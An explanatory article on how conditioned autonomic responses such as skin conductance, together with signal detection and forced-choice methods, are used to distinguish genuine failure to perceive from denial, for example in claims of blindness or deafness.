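# Using conditioned autonomic responses to tell failure to perceive from denial of perceiving

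## What the test is meant to decide

A conditioned autonomic response is a bodily reaction, such as brief sweating, that a person learns to make to a harmless light or sound because it has repeatedly come with something unpleasant. ("Autonomic" refers to the part of the nervous system that runs sweating, heartbeat and digestion without deliberate control.) Psychologists and physicians have used such responses to examine whether people who report not seeing or hearing something failed to perceive it, or perceived it and are denying it. Further questioning rarely settles the matter, because the new answers come from the same person whose report is in doubt.

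Suppose a man says an accident has left him blind. An examiner tapes two electrodes to his fingers and repeatedly flashes a blue light in front of him, giving him a mild electric shock on the wrist as each flash ends. Between these flashes she shows him an equally bright yellow light, never with a shock. She then flashes the blue light without the shock and asks him what he saw. He says he saw nothing. His fingers sweat a few seconds after the blue flash but not after the yellow one.

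### The basic design

The examiner has used classical conditioning, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov worked out on dogs that learned to salivate at signals for food. *Don't fear 'fear conditioning'* (Lonsdorf, Menz and colleagues, 2017), a methods guide from fourteen European laboratories, dates the human work on fear to 1920, when Watson and Rayner taught an infant to fear a rat by pairing it with a loud, startling noise. In the blind man's case, the shock is the unconditioned stimulus, as the noise was for the infant, because people react to it without having to learn to. The blue light is the conditioned stimulus, or CS+, which has its effect only because it was paired with the shock.

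The yellow light is the control stimulus, or CS−. Without it, the examiner could infer very little from the man's sweating. Skin conductance, the ease with which a small current passes across the skin, rises whenever the sweat glands become active. *A cardiorespiratory classifier of voluntary and involuntary electrodermal activity* lists a deep breath, a bitten tongue, mental effort and startling noises as causes, along with spontaneous rises that have no evident cause. A man waiting for the next shock will also sweat now and then, whatever the examiner shows him. She therefore needs the differential response, which is his response to the blue light, or CS+, minus his response to the CS−. If blue regularly produces a larger response than yellow, something in him is telling the two apart.

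Experimenters have also used screams, blasts of air and film clips in place of shocks. But Tyson, Dawoodjee and colleagues (2025), in *Fear Conditioning With Film Clip and Electric Shock Unconditioned Stimuli*, report that in earlier studies shocks produced stronger conditioned skin responses than sounds or films did, even where participants found the sounds or films more intense and more unpleasant. The choice of conditioned stimulus is much freer. Lonsdorf and colleagues note that lights, tones, touches, smells and tastes have all been used. The same design can therefore test a claim of deafness or numbness as readily as one of blindness. If the CS+ is repeatedly presented without the shock, the learned response fades (extinction), which limits the number of test trials the examiner can run.

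The test measures sweat because people do not normally produce it at will. Most older checks on a claimed loss depended on behaviour that the claimant controlled. *By Land and By Air* (2023), a doctor's memoir, describes testing veterans' hearing by having them turn their backs while he stepped away repeating numbers and measured the distance. A veteran who wanted a worse result could stop answering sooner. *Malingering*, an old medical text, says that a determined impostor could feign amaurosis, the former name for blindness in an eye that looks healthy, so well that only careful watching would expose him. He could even use drugs to produce the wide pupil that physicians expected to find. An involuntary sign is therefore not conclusive by itself, because someone may be able to produce it artificially.

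The same caution applies to sweating. A deep breath raises skin conductance, and some people can learn some control over it by training with a display of their own readings. The comparison with the CS− makes such tricks harder to use, though. If our blind man bit his tongue at random moments, he would only make the recording noisier. To cancel the difference between his responses to blue and yellow, he would have to bite it when the yellow light comes on, which he could do only if he knew when that was.

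### Five explanations of "I did not see it"

The simplest explanation is non-detection, meaning that the stimulus leaves no usable trace in the person's processing. Someone standing next to a dog whistle says he hears nothing because the pitch is too high for human ears, and being more willing to cooperate would not change his report. If the man in the laboratory is blind in this way, the blue light cannot have become a signal for the shocks, so his skin response should not differ between blue and yellow.

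A stimulus can also affect someone who has no conscious experience of it, which is called registration without awareness. For example, a sleeper may pull up the blanket as the room cools, then sincerely say in the morning that she did not feel cold. A related case is prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognise faces. *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia* concerns bodily signs of recognition in that condition. People with prosopagnosia still see the face in front of them, so they lack awareness only of whose face it is. Whether a light that a person does not experience at all can set off a conditioned response is a harder question, with a long experimental literature.

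A person may also honestly answer "no" after a faint experience. In a hearing test, a listener who is unsure whether they heard a beep or only expected one may not press the button, while another listener with identical ears would. The two have the same sensitivity, which is how well each can tell a beep from silence, but different criteria, which are how much evidence each requires before saying "yes". The cautious listener isn't lying, but "I heard nothing" overstates what they know.

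A person may also have a clear enough experience but report it wrongly later, because she has forgotten it or mistaken it for something else. Someone asked in the evening whether the church bells rang at noon may say no because she has forgotten them, even though she heard and counted them at the time. Or she may say that nobody knocked because she took the knocking for the water pipes. Likewise, a man in a dim laboratory who notices a flicker and attributes it to his own blinking will answer "no" when the examiner asks about a light.

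The last case is denial, in which the person perceives the stimulus and knows it, but claims not to have perceived it. For example, a child hears the call to supper, keeps playing for fifteen minutes, and then says he didn't hear it.

Of these five explanations, only non-detection predicts that the blue light will produce no more sweat than the yellow one. Under the other four, the blue light could produce more. A clearly larger response to blue is therefore good evidence against non-detection, but by itself it does little to distinguish among the other four. The absence of a difference does not establish non-detection either, because some people condition weakly and any learned response fades.

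### Why someone would deny it

Physicians discuss gain more than any other motive. *Clinical Anatomy and Diagnostic Challenges in Peripheral Nerve Trauma* gives the American Psychiatric Association's definition of malingering as intentionally producing false or grossly exaggerated problems, usually for an external reward such as compensation, release from military duty, escape from prosecution, or drugs. *Malingering* describes an old case in which a soldier feigned a crippled leg through so much treatment that the leg wasted. When he was promised a discharge, he was so happy that he forgot to limp on the way back to his fort, where his commander met him.

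People may also deny perceiving something for reasons other than money. A participant in an experiment may want to please the experimenter. This matters most in hypnosis, where the hypnotist has just told the subject that he will see nothing and the subject is eager to do well, so "I see nothing" is the cooperative answer whatever he sees. Embarrassment is another motive. If a psychologist flashes an obscene word on a screen, a polite student may not want to admit reading it. That possibility complicates research on perceptual defence, the supposed tendency to be slow in recognising threatening or taboo words. *Investigation of the galvanic skin response in a perceptual defense situation* (Ware, 1956) examined the skin's response in this setting.

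The motive most specific to this test is the wish to stay consistent. The man in our example has told his employer, his insurer and his family that he is blind. Admitting to one blue flash would cast doubt on everything he has said since the accident, so he might keep denying it even after the money has stopped mattering. Someone who really is mostly blind, but has a little remaining vision and notices that the examiner suspects him, may also deny seeing a glimmer, for fear that admitting it would be taken as proof that he was faking all along.

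A motive to fake a sensory loss is not evidence of faking, since honest people also apply for compensation. The Ophthalmologist's *Truth Lies and Ophthalmology* describes malingerers as often young adults under pressure at work or over money, but many honest people also fit this description. It contrasts malingerers with patients who have a conversion reaction, whom it describes as convinced of their illness and having no hidden aim. Conversion reaction is one of several names for functional sensory loss, a loss of sight or hearing that damage to the sensory system does not explain and that the physician does not assume to be faked. Physicians formerly called it hysterical.

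*Clinical Anatomy and Diagnostic Challenges* counts labelling a genuine patient a malingerer among the most sensitive errors in the field, one that damages both medical care and legal proceedings. *A Critique of the Stenger Test*, an opinion piece on a standard check for feigned deafness in one ear, argues that audiologists have been too quick to accuse patients whose results vary from one test to the next. It suggests that these patients' hearing may fluctuate and proposes the name "unstable hearing thresholds". This is more a conjecture than a finding, since the piece acknowledges that such fluctuation is not yet understood. Still, an honest patient with inconsistent results can produce the same audiogram as someone who is feigning.

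### The inference in three steps

Put as simply as possible, the case against the man in the laboratory goes like this:

1. His skin responded to the blue light, so the light registered.
2. The light registered, so he perceived it.
3. He perceived it, so he was lying when he said that he saw nothing.

These three claims are about different things, and evidence for one may not support the others. People tend to treat them as the same claim, and all three would be true in the ordinary case of a sighted person who is lying about what they can see.

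The first is a claim about physiology. Supporting it requires a recording in which blue reliably produces a stronger response than yellow, and a procedure that gives the man no other way of knowing when a shock is due, such as a click from the lamp or a predictable order of trials. An older experiment without conditioning shows that this kind of evidence can be convincing. *Organic and Hysterical Anesthesia* reports skin responses to pinpricks and light touches on numb areas. Seven patients had injuries that cut the peripheral sensory pathway, and one had a completely severed spinal cord. No response appeared where the nerve or cord lesion was complete. All seven patients with hysterical numbness responded normally. The groups are small, but their responses differed clearly.

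The second step is to determine what those seven patients felt. A normal skin response would be expected if they felt the pin and denied it, but equally if the signal reached their sweat glands and they felt nothing. To decide between the two, an examiner needs evidence about the patient's experience: what he means by "no", how readily he says "yes", and how accurately he answers when he must choose, even though he claims to be guessing.

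The third step concerns knowledge and intention. The man sweated because the light had been paired with shocks, and he would have sweated just as much had he answered "blue". The test therefore does not detect lying, as a lie detector is popularly thought to do, and nobody has found a bodily response that occurs only in lying. *What can visual electrophysiology tell about possible visual-field defects in paediatric patients* describes an 11-year-old girl who had complained of failing sight for five months and whose visual fields had shrunk. Recordings of the electrical activity evoked by visual patterns were normal, and the next day her acuity and fields were normal too. The paper lists her case under malingering, but *Phenotypic Analysis of Intentionally Created Monocular Visual Field Defects* describes functional visual loss, which it distinguishes from deliberate feigning, as most frequent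 in girls aged nine to eleven. The recordings are strong evidence that the girl's visual system worked, but they cannot show that she was pretending.

In *Cochlear, brain stem, and cortical evoked responses in nonorganic hearing loss*, Sohmer, Bauberger-Tell and colleagues examined 30 people with suspected nonorganic hearing loss, meaning loss without a physical cause. They combined electrical measurements with psychiatric evaluation to sort such cases into several categories, one of which was consciously faking hearing loss for gain.

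### Several histories

The test has no single inventor. Audiologists, physicians and hypnosis researchers arrived at similar designs for different purposes, and not all of them needed the whole inference. By the late 1940s audiologists were using the skin response to measure hearing. An infant can neither report a tone nor lie about hearing it, so with infants they could nearly stop at the first step of the inference. Physicians faced with functional blindness had patients who claimed not to see, and often an insurer or an army wanted to know whether to believe them. Hypnosis researchers could condition a person who saw or heard normally, then suggest blindness or deafness and test whether the learned response persisted.

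Meanwhile, laboratory psychologists were testing ordinary volunteers with stimuli too brief or too weak to notice. *Laboratory Studies of Behavior without Awareness* (Adams, 1957) reviewed this work, including an experiment in which subjects discriminated between briefly flashed syllables that had been paired with shock and others that had not, even when they failed to identify the syllables in words. These subjects had no pension at stake and little reason to lie. The psychologists hoped to find responses in people who reported seeing nothing, but a physician assessing a disability claim might have taken the same responses as proof of fraud.

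## Building and scoring the conditioned response

All of these researchers first had to condition someone to show a reliably larger skin response after the CS+ than after the CS−. The procedure involves many small choices, and a careless one can produce this difference in someone who does not perceive the stimuli or eliminate it in someone who does.

### Training

The examiner of our blind man starts with two lights, which should differ only in colour. People learn faster about bright or loud stimuli, so she gives both lights the same brightness, size and duration. She also uses a single lamp for both, so that neither its warmth nor the click of a switch reveals the colour. The two colours should not be too similar, because learned fear spreads to stimuli that resemble the CS+. If the man's response to turquoise spreads to green, she has little difference left to measure.

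One colour may also bother him more than the other. Researchers with many participants control for this by swapping the roles of the stimuli between participants. In *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning*, Hopkins, Schultz and colleagues (2015) showed students a kitchen scene in which one of two similar objects, such as a white pot and a grey pot, signalled a shock. Each object was the CS+ for some students and the CS− for an equal number of others. With only one man to test, the examiner can at least toss a coin to decide which colour signals the shock.

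Almost any new stimulus makes people sweat at first, so she then shows him each light a few times without a shock to let that reaction fade. *Increased perceived self-efficacy facilitates the extinction of fear in healthy participants* used three such trials per stimulus. Many more could slow the later conditioning, because people take longer to associate a stimulus with a shock after seeing it repeatedly without one.

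The strength of the shock depends on the person. Hopkins and colleagues obtained written consent, then gave each student at most five shocks of rising strength. The student rated each one from 0 (no sensation) to 10 (painful but tolerable), and the first shock rated 10 set the level for the experiment. Lonsdorf and colleagues describe the usual target as gentler, unpleasant but not painful. They advise using few shocks to set the level, because people get used to them, and asking for another rating after training. If the shock has come to feel like nothing, the examiner can conclude little about the man's sight from a missing response. Consent also needs more care with a claimant than with a student earning course credit. He may fear that his insurer will treat a refusal as a confession, so he needs to know beforehand how refusing or stopping would affect his claim.

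Laboratories commonly present each stimulus 5 to 20 times during training, with equal numbers of CS+ and CS− trials, although a response can appear after a single pairing. The examiner also has to decide whether every blue flash should bring a shock. If every flash does, the man learns quickly, but his response also fades quickly once the shocks stop. If only some do, he gets used to flashes without a shock and continues to expect shocks after they stop. The self-efficacy study paired 60% of its CS+ trials with shock for this reason. The first and last blue flashes of training should both bring a shock, because unshocked flashes at the start slow the learning and unshocked flashes at the end begin to undo it.

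Sweating is slow, so each flash has to last several seconds. Hopkins and colleagues showed their scene for eight seconds and gave the half-second shock at the very end, which left time for a response to the scene before the response to the shock. A blank screen followed, for 20 seconds on average. *EzySCR*, which describes a scoring tool, explains that such gaps are needed because skin conductance falls slowly after each peak, so a response that starts before the previous one has faded can look smaller than it is. Lonsdorf and colleagues recommend at least six seconds between stimuli and preferably more. The gaps should also vary in length, or the man could learn to sweat at regular intervals.

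Most experimenters shuffle the order of trials but allow no more than two of the same kind in a row, as Hopkins and colleagues did with their 32 trials. The rule prevents long runs, but anyone who has noticed it knows after two shocks in a row that the next trial is safe, whether or not he can see the light. For the trials that decide the case, the examiner does better with an order that the person being tested can't work out from the shocks.

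Finally, she checks that the training worked. While he acknowledges perceiving both stimuli, the CS+ must produce the larger response over several trials. Otherwise, a missing response later might only mean that he never learned. A man who says he is always blind never acknowledges seeing the stimuli, but she can still train him with two tones that he agrees he can hear. If his skin response becomes larger for the tone used as the CS+, she knows that he can be conditioned and that her equipment can detect the response.

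### Pairing before the denial or during it

With some sensory losses, the person still openly perceives the stimuli under some conditions. A hypnotist can lift a suggestion of blindness, and someone who claims to be deaf in one ear admits to hearing with the other. The examiner can then choose when to pair the stimulus with the shock.

She can train the man while he reports seeing the colors and test him while he denies seeing them. If blue still produces more sweat than yellow during the denial, then blue registered at that moment, well enough to be told from yellow and to trigger the learned response. This version is more direct, and he has little to do because the learning is already done. However, the response wears off as she tests it. A missing response could also come from the change of situation, since a subject who has just heard a hypnotist's soothing voice may have stopped expecting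 shocks.

Alternatively, she can pair the blue light with the shock while he says that he sees nothing, and test him later, when he says that he sees both lights. A larger response to blue than to the other light on the first test trials would show that the pairings had a lasting effect. He also has less reason to interfere with the recording by then, since he no longer denies seeing anything. But a larger response to blue requires more of his nervous system, which must register the light, link it with the shock and keep the link until the test. Its absence is therefore hard to interpret, especially if people must notice that a stimulus predicts shock before they show a conditioned skin response, which researchers dispute. She must also give no shocks during the test, or he will learn the link from those shocks instead.

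When the loss is permanent, both the pairing and the test have to take place during it. *In the Blink of an Eye* (Åsli and Flaten, 2012) describes a patient with damage to the visual cortex on both sides who came to startle more strongly in response to a light that served as the CS+. It also cites experiments in which people's skin responses came to differ between tones too quiet for them to hear. Such results show that the stimulus registered during the loss, but they include no period without the loss for comparison.

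### Recording and scoring the sweat

The sympathetic system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands. To pick up the activity of its nerves, the examiner puts two electrodes where people sweat when tense. Laboratories have used the fingers, palm and sole of the foot. The examiner gives the shock on the other side of the body.

The recording shows a slowly drifting level of conductance with brief rises on top of it, called skin conductance responses (SCRs). Suppose the man's conductance averages 4.00 microsiemens, the usual unit, over the two seconds before a blue flash and peaks at 4.35 about four seconds after the flash begins. His SCR to blue is 0.35. At the next yellow flash, his conductance rises from 4.20 to 4.25, an SCR of 0.05. The differential response for this pair of trials is 0.35 minus 0.05, or 0.30.

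To exclude spontaneous rises, she counts only rises that meet set limits on timing and size. Lonsdorf and colleagues give the usual limits. The rise should begin one to four seconds after the stimulus, peak half a second to five seconds later, and exceed a minimum set somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05 microsiemens. Laboratories vary considerably in the limits they use. *Methodological implications of sample size and extinction gradient*, which pools six studies with 379 participants, takes the peak between 0.9 and 5 seconds after the stimulus begins. *Measuring fear* accepts a peak as late as seven seconds. *A Preliminary Test of Novelty-Facilitated Extinction in Individuals With Pathological Anxiety* scores a rise as zero unless it exceeds 0.2 microsiemens, which excludes a rise of 0.1 that many laboratories would count. It also leaves out CS+ trials that ended in a shock, because sweating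 caused by the shock could affect the score.

The choice of baseline matters too. In the example the examiner subtracted the average level before the flash. If the man's conductance is drifting downwards, this method can give him a negative response, which Lonsdorf and colleagues call physiologically implausible. Measuring from the low point where the rise begins avoids the problem. Either method is defensible, but an examiner who tries both and keeps whichever result suggests he is denying what he perceives has no evidence. She should write down her baseline rule before the recording starts and give the scoring to someone who doesn't know which trials were blue.

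People also differ greatly in how much they sweat. One person might produce average responses of 0.40 to the CS+ and 0.10 to the CS−, and another 0.04 and 0.01. Both respond four times as strongly to the CS+, but the raw differences are 0.30 and 0.03. Researchers often correct for this by dividing each response by the person's largest response. If the largest responses are 0.80 and 0.08, both differences become 0.375. Another method converts each response to a z-score, which is its distance from the person's own average in units of how much that person's responses usually vary. Many researchers first take logarithms or square roots so that a few huge responses do not dominate the average. She needs none of these corrections if she only wants to know whether this man's blue response exceeds his yellow one on a given pair of trials, because none of them changes which is larger.

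### People whose skin hardly responds

Some people produce few SCRs to anything, and researchers often drop them as "non-responders". They also drop "non-learners", whose responses to the CS+ and CS− do not differ enough. For *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions in fear conditioning* (2019), Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues searched six months of publications and found 11 papers that used 11 different definitions to exclude non-learners. The studies in these papers excluded between 2% and 74% of their participants, although the highest figure also includes non-responders.

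They advise identifying non-responders by their reaction to the shock, never by their reaction to the CS+ or CS−. In one of their data sets, participants failed to respond to 10% of the shocks, 38% of the CS+ presentations and 59% of the CS− presentations. Even people who see a coloured light perfectly well, then, often fail to respond to it. The three participants who failed to respond to more than two thirds of the shocks also produced no response to the CS+ or CS−, so the measure was useless for them. Before training, the examiner can check for non-responders by asking for a deep breath, which should make conductance rise, and by watching for a similar rise while she sets the shock level. If there is no rise, she should check for a loose electrode before concluding that the person is a non-responder.

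In a test of perception, excluding people based on their responses to the CS+ would bias the results as well as lose data. *Morning blue light treatment improves sleep complaints*, a study of post-traumatic stress, dropped 14 participants because they made fewer than two responses of at least 0.05 microsiemens to a CS+. If the examiner applied that rule to the denied period, she would exclude most of the people who truly do not detect the light, and everyone left would look like a perceiver.

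Calling someone a non-learner is also often wrong. In the 2019 analysis by Lonsdorf and colleagues, people whose SCRs did not distinguish the two stimuli, or were even larger to the CS−, still reported clearly more fear of the CS+, so they had learned the difference even though their SCRs did not show it. In a sample of 268, people with higher general anxiety scores tended to show smaller differences between CS+ and CS−. If this holds outside the laboratory, an anxious claimant could fail to show a difference for reasons unrelated to his sight.

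### Startle and pupil size

When sweat is unreliable, the examiner can measure blinking instead. A sudden burst of loud noise makes people blink, and they blink harder when they expect a shock. Electrodes below the eye record the activity of the muscle that closes the lid. Åsli and Flaten prefer this measure to SCRs for two reasons. Sweating increases with any excitement, pleasant or unpleasant, whereas the blink grows stronger with fear and weaker with enjoyment. The blink also responds much faster. In the studies they review, a CS+ that had overlapped with the shock during training strengthened the blink within 30 to 100 milliseconds. They argue that this is too quick for deliberate thought, so a person would have little chance of adjusting his blink on purpose.

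The noise used to trigger the blink is itself unpleasant, and Lonsdorf and colleagues cite evidence that it can alter the learning it is supposed to measure. Timing also matters, because a faint stimulus just before the noise weakens the blink and can partly cancel the effect of fear. Someone who hears nothing won't startle at a noise, so a test for deafness can use a puff of air instead.

Pupils widen with arousal, and a camera can record them without electrodes on the skin. The change begins within a few tenths of a second, which permits shorter gaps between trials. Hopkins and colleagues recorded pupil size alongside SCRs partly to find out whether it was more sensitive and consistent. Pupil size suits tones better than lights, because pupils also respond to light directly, through a midbrain pathway. Any difference in brightness between blue and yellow could therefore be mistaken for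 learned fear. Even a normal pupil reflex would not establish that the man sees, because light can narrow the pupils of someone whose visual cortex no longer works. For testing a claim of blindness, sweat or startle is usually the better measure.

### Faults that imitate or hide conditioning

After a few shocks, a man may become jumpy and sweat at a cough or a creaking chair. He may also sweat at the blue light without having connected it with the shock. Psychologists call this sensitisation. It should affect his responses to blue and yellow alike, so the comparison between them controls for it.

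If the examiner shows yellow 20 times and then blue once, the novelty of blue may itself produce a large response. She could not call that a conditioned response, but it would still be evidence against non-detection, because the man's body would have had to distinguish blue from yellow. It would be more serious if a difference between the blue and yellow trials reached him through a sense other than sight.

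The examiner can reveal which color is next through her behavior. If she knows that blue is next, she may hold her breath or lean towards the recorder, and a blind man waiting for shocks will be listening closely. A computer should therefore choose the order and run the lights while she sits elsewhere. She can also run the same sequence with the lamp covered. If responses on "blue" and "yellow" trials still differ, something other than light is causing the difference.

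Responses can also disappear through extinction or habituation, even when perception is unchanged. In habituation, people sweat less and less at any repeated stimulus. Lonsdorf and colleagues point out that extinction and habituation are hard to separate in SCRs. Because both weaken the response over time, the early probes are the most valuable. If the man can openly perceive the light at other times, the examiner can retrain him between short sets of probes.

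A subject might also try to suppress the response. In the thesis *Suppression of the Galvanic Skin Response by Cognitively Mediated Behavior*, subjects earned rewards for reducing their skin response over 20 trials. Those who got feedback after each trial reduced it more than those who knew about the reward but got no feedback. The examiner should therefore keep the recording out of the man's sight.

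The most awkward finding for this method is that instructions alone can produce the skin response. In *The Verbal Conditioning of the Galvanic Skin Reflex*, Cook and Harris (1937) told subjects that a shock would follow a light. The light then produced the response, although the two had never been paired. Lonsdorf and colleagues report the same pattern in modern work. When experimenters explain which stimulus brings the shock, responses to the stimuli usually differ at once, whereas the difference develops gradually in people who have to find out for themselves. Conditioned SCRs also often vanish immediately when people hear that no more shocks will come.

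A "conditioned" skin response may therefore reflect only the belief that a shock is coming. If the examiner trains in the open and probes during the denied period, this barely weakens the inference that the light registered. The man's body must still detect the blue light to respond to it, however he came to expect the shock. But if she pairs the light with shocks during the denied period and tests later, such a belief can ruin the experiment. Suppose she asks between the two stages, "Did you notice that the blue light brought the shocks?" He may then sweat at blue because of her question, even if none of the earlier flashes registered.

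The examiner may also abolish the response, even in a man with perfect sight, if she removes the shock electrodes before the probes or reassures him that the unpleasant part is over. In the six pooled studies, participants were told that they "may or may not receive shocks" in the next phase, which is true and maintains the expectation of shock. Cook and Harris's result also means that an examiner who explains the signal in advance can get a stable response from fewer shocks.

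### A test of one person

Most conditioning studies compare group averages, but the examiner is testing one man. A simple design for him uses five lights that differ only in colour. During training, a shock sometimes follows the blue light but never the other four. This takes longer than training with two lights because there is more to learn. The examiner then runs six blocks without shocks, showing each light once per block in a new random order. If each light lasts 8 seconds and the gaps average 20 seconds, the 30 presentations take 14 minutes.

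In each block she notes which light produced the largest SCR and counts the block as a hit if it was blue. A man whose body does not distinguish the lights will still produce some hits by chance. Blue is equally likely to fall in any of the five positions, so it should produce the largest response in about one block in five, or 1.2 times in six blocks. The random order also controls for habituation, because even if the first light in a block tends to produce the largest response, blue will be first only one time in five.

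The chance of at least four hits is the sum of the chances of exactly four, five and six:

15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.017

The 15 is the number of ways to choose which four of the six blocks are hits, and the 6 is the number of ways to choose five. Four or more hits would occur by luck in about one test in 60. Three or more would occur in about one in ten, so three hits are weak evidence. She must set the threshold at four hits before she sees the data.

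Many presentations produce no SCR, so some blocks will end in a tie, perhaps with five zeros. If she counts a hit only when the response to blue is strictly the largest, ties can only lower the probability of getting the result by chance, so 0.017 becomes an upper limit on that probability.

The figure applies to one man tested once. If she tests 20 people who detect nothing, the chance that at least one gets four hits is about 29%. She will also miss many people who do detect the light. If a sighted man's skin response is highest for blue in 60% of blocks, he will reach four hits only about 54% of the time. If it is highest for blue in 80% of blocks, he will reach four hits about 90% of the time. More blocks would help if the response lasted, but by the end of the sixth he has already had six blue flashes in a row without a shock, which can weaken it.

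## Measuring what the subject's "no" means

Suppose the man's skin response is largest for blue in five of the six blocks. His body very probably distinguishes blue from the other colours, but he has told the examiner each time that he saw nothing. He may have had no experience of the light, a faint one he did not think worth mentioning, or a clear one he is hiding. The examiner can narrow down these possibilities by changing what she asks him and counting his answers.

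### Sensitivity and caution

Whether someone says "yes" to "Did you see a light?" depends on his criterion as well as his sensitivity, as it did for the two listeners in the hearing test. The examiner can use signal detection theory to measure the two separately, but she needs to include blank trials, on which she asks the question without having shown a light. A "yes" after a light is a hit, and a "yes" after a blank is a false alarm.

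The theory assumes that even a blank produces some evidence of a light, because nerve cells fire at random and people imagine things. The amount varies from trial to trial and follows a bell curve. A real light moves the whole curve upwards without changing its width. The person says "yes" when the evidence on a trial exceeds his criterion. His sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

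d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of lights to which he says "yes", and F is the false alarm rate, the share of blanks to which he says "yes". The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from its centre. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If he says "yes" equally often to lights and blanks, d′ is 0. The formula for his criterion is:

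c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the criterion lies halfway between the two centres. It is positive for cautious people, who favour "no", and negative for people who favour "yes".

Take another patient, a woman with very poor sight who says "yes" to 20% of lights and 2% of blanks. Since z(0.20) is −0.842 and z(0.02) is −2.054:

d′ = −0.842 − (−2.054) ≈ 1.21

c = −½[−0.842 + (−2.054)] ≈ 1.45

She misses 80 of every 100 lights, but that rate makes her seem closer to blind than she is. Someone with the same sensitivity but no bias toward either answer (c = 0) would say "yes" to 73% of lights and 27% of blanks. That person would miss only 27 lights in 100, so about 53 of her 80 misses are due to her caution.

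The examiner can check this with a forced-choice test. The light comes in one of two short intervals, and the woman must say which, even if she feels she is guessing. She only has to judge which interval gave more evidence of a light, not whether the evidence is good enough for a "yes". The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages d′, but its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single amount, because both amounts vary. She should therefore pick the right interval about 80% of the time (the proportion whose z is 1.21/√2, or 0.86), even though she reports only 20% of the lights.

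Estimating these figures reliably takes many trials. With 50 lights and 50 blanks, a false alarm rate of 2% is a single "yes" to a blank. If she says "yes" to one more blank, her d′ falls to 0.91. If she never says "yes" to a blank, z(F) is minus infinity, and the usual remedy of adding 0.5 to each of the four counts gives a d′ of about 1.51.

The formulas also assume that she says "yes" whenever her evidence exceeds her criterion, which a liar does not do. The man in our example says "no" to every light and every blank. His hit and false alarm rates are therefore equal, and his d′ is 0 whether he sees nothing or sees perfectly and has decided to admit nothing. A man who sees every light but admits to only one in five could produce the same numbers as the cautious woman.

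Even in honest people, the same change in c can have different causes. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues, 2026) tested 505 people in three experiments with faint striped patches. In the first two, participants sometimes said whether a patch was present and sometimes adjusted the contrast of a second patch until it matched what they had seen. When they lost five points for a miss and only one for a false alarm, they said "present" more often, even on blank trials, and set the second patch to zero contrast less often. But when they set it above zero, they chose about the same contrast as before. The penalty apparently changed what they were willing to claim but had little effect on how the patches looked. A small cue that drew their attention to the side of the patch did make them set higher contrasts.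 Both manipulations produced more "present" answers, and d′ and c alone could not have distinguished them.

A disability claimant has the opposite incentive, since a "yes" could cost him his pension. The examiner should expect a high c from him whether he is being careful or lying.

### Taking "not seen" literally

Many experimenters ask "seen or not seen?" after every trial and describe any effect of the stimulus on the "not seen" trials as unconscious. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* (Schmidt, 2015) argues that this is a mistake because it assumes that people who answer "not seen" are always in the same state and describe it correctly.

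In signal detection theory, evidence varies continuously, and there is no point at which seeing begins. "Not seen" means only that the evidence fell below the subject's criterion for "seen". With a more lenient criterion, the same evidence would have led him to say "seen", so a miss does not show that the stimulus was invisible. If he is asked whether the lamp was on, the examiner can estimate his criterion because she knows when it was on. She can't estimate his criterion for classifying his own experience this way, because she can't observe the experience and so can't count how often he said "not seen" after a faint one.

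Discarding the "seen" trials makes this problem worse. Schmidt compares it to testing a medicine, leaving out the patients who die, and concluding that everyone else does well on it. Suppose the examiner shows a volunteer the same light 100 times and he says "not seen" after 10 of them. The light is well above his threshold. On those 10 trials the sensory evidence may have been weaker, or he may have briefly been stricter about what he called "seen", but the procedure would still count all 10 as unconscious perception.

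### Other ways of asking

Schmidt would still ask people about their experience, but with finer scales. He also wants researchers to vary the visibility of the stimulus deliberately and compare results across all the ratings. One scale he describes has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. On this scale, the cautious woman can report a weak impression that she would otherwise report as "no". The review *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that several apparent cases of unconscious perception disappeared when researchers replaced "seen" and "not seen" with graded scales.

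The wording of a scale and the number of its levels can still change the result. Schmidt expects people to choose "not seen" more often when there are two options than when there are twenty. When Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues mixed a present-or-absent question with a task of adjusting a patch's contrast, people set the contrast to zero less often when 90% of trials contained a patch than they did in a neutral condition. That difference disappeared in the third experiment, which used only the adjustment task. An examiner who wants graded answers should therefore avoid mixing them with "Was there a light?"

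She can also ask how sure the man is. Dienes and Perner's *Assumptions of a subjective measure of consciousness* describes two ways of using the answer. Under the guessing criterion, she checks whether the answers he calls guesses are right more often than expected by chance. If so, he has used knowledge he did not know he had. Under the zero-correlation criterion, she checks whether he is more confident when he is right than when he is wrong. If he isn't, he apparently cannot tell knowing from guessing. Both criteria require a series of answers and cannot be applied to a single one.

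Dienes and Perner point out a case in which the second criterion fails. Volunteers study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings obey them. Some may invent rules that fit everything they studied but give the right answer for only half of the new strings. They know what they believe and how firmly, but their confidence would not track their accuracy, so the criterion would wrongly classify their knowledge as unconscious. Schmidt worries about the word "guess". If people have only four levels of confidence, they may use the lowest for weak hunches as well as pure guesses, and a finer scale would remove some of the apparent unconscious knowledge.

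Someone who is hiding what he sees can easily defeat all these questions by picking "no experience" and calling every answer a guess.

A forced-choice test makes it harder for the subject to conceal what he perceives, because he must give answers that the examiner can mark. If he gets 80 of 100 right, he is using information from the light, even if he denies seeing it. The score doesn't show whether he experienced the light, since he might be guessing sincerely and well, as some patients with damage to the visual cortex appear to do. A score near 50 doesn't prove that he detected nothing. He may fail a colour test because he noticed a flash but not its colour, or he may see every light and deliberately get half of them wrong.

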